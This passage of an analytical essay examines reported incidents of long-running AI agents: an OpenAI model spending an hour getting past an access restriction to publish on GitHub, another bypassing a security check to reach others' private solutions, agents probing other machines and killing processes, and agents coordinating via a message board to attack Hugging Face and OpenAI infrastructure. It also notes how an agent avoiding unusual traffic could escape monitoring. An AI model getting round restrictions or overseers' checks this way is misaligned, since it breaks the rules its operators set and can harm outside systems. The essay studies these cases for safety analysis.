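In the most serious run, the agent seems to have competently pursued its assigned task by means nobody wanted. In the other runs, it is harder to tell whether the agent's behaviour reflects its aims or the set-up. AISI could learn more by running Mythos 5 again on a corrected version of the exercise that explicitly bans contacting outsiders and has no real outsiders within reach.

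### An hour spent looking for a way round

The most direct evidence about persistence comes from a model that OpenAI built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying. In one test, it had to improve the training of a small language model and post the results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The benchmark's instructions were to publish results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed those instead, spent an hour finding a way past the restriction that blocked outside access, and published its work, a step on which earlier models had given up.

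This looks like what we would observe from planning that doesn't stop, but the comparison with earlier models doesn't isolate the effect of persistence, because the new model may also be better at finding weaknesses. Suppose one agent has a 1% chance of getting past a restriction on each attempt and makes 100 attempts, while another has a 20% chance and makes five. Their overall chances of success are about 63% and 67%, so success alone doesn't show whether persistence or skill made the difference. The hour of searching is better evidence that persistence mattered here, because a model that stopped at the first obstacle would have published nothing, however skilled it was.

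Persistence alone isn't enough to cause trouble, however. OpenAI says the same model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, a task where it would have been wrong to give up at the first obstacle. But the model didn't reliably distinguish between obstacles it should try to get around, such as a gap in a proof, and rules it should obey, such as a rule against publishing.

Each of the three readings fits some of OpenAI's examples:

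- The GitHub case began with contradictory instructions, though these explain only where the model tried to publish, and not why it got round a restriction to do so.
- In another case, the model had to solve a problem and tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security check blocked it, the model found a way round the check and openly said that this was what it was doing. This looks more like competent pursuit of a proxy.
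- Even after OpenAI had added new safeguards, the model explored other machines without good reason, and once tried to shut down every process it could on a machine because some commands had stalled. Nothing suggests that these actions served a hidden goal.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. When it trained the model to remember them better, the model stayed aligned for longer. This suggests one way an agent can be both inconsistent and persistent. If it forgets a restriction but remembers the task, it will keep working without the limits that made the work acceptable. OpenAI paused access to the model, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and restored limited access. It reports no serious attempts to get round the safeguards since, but it changed the training and the monitoring together, so we can't tell how much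 each helped.

### Who notices, and what goes unseen

We know about these cases only because somebody noticed them. An agent that wanders off its task or gives up usually leaves nothing for an investigator to find, while one that works towards a single end for days may set off alarms. Incident reports therefore over-represent persistent agents, so they don't refute the finding that models' mistakes become less consistent over long tasks. They may also miss the most successful deception. AISI discovered its incident because monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, and an agent that had avoided generating such traffic might have gone unnoticed.

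We also can't use these cases to estimate the risk in ordinary use. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, but they included most of those that found the message board. In both cybersecurity exercises, the testers asked the agents to hack something and switched off filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the agents' skill at hacking was no surprise. But the testers hadn't asked them to attack anyone outside the exercise.

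None of the incidents was a catastrophe. People cut off the agents' access, refused their code or paused the model. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' credentials, some of them merely told the others or decided to wait. They didn't all back off, however, as OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. But none of the agents came close to taking power from people permanently, which would have required keeping control while people tried to stop them.

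The cases don't show a lasting fixed objective either. The agents got their tasks from the people testing them, and in the Hugging Face and AISI cases their runs lasted days at most. In the Hugging Face attack, the agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which went on to coordinate hundreds of others. The project could continue after the first agent's run ended because other agents chose to act on these written messages. To find out whether a model has a more permanent aim, researchers would have to give it unrelated tasks, without those messages, and see whether it kept working towards the same end.
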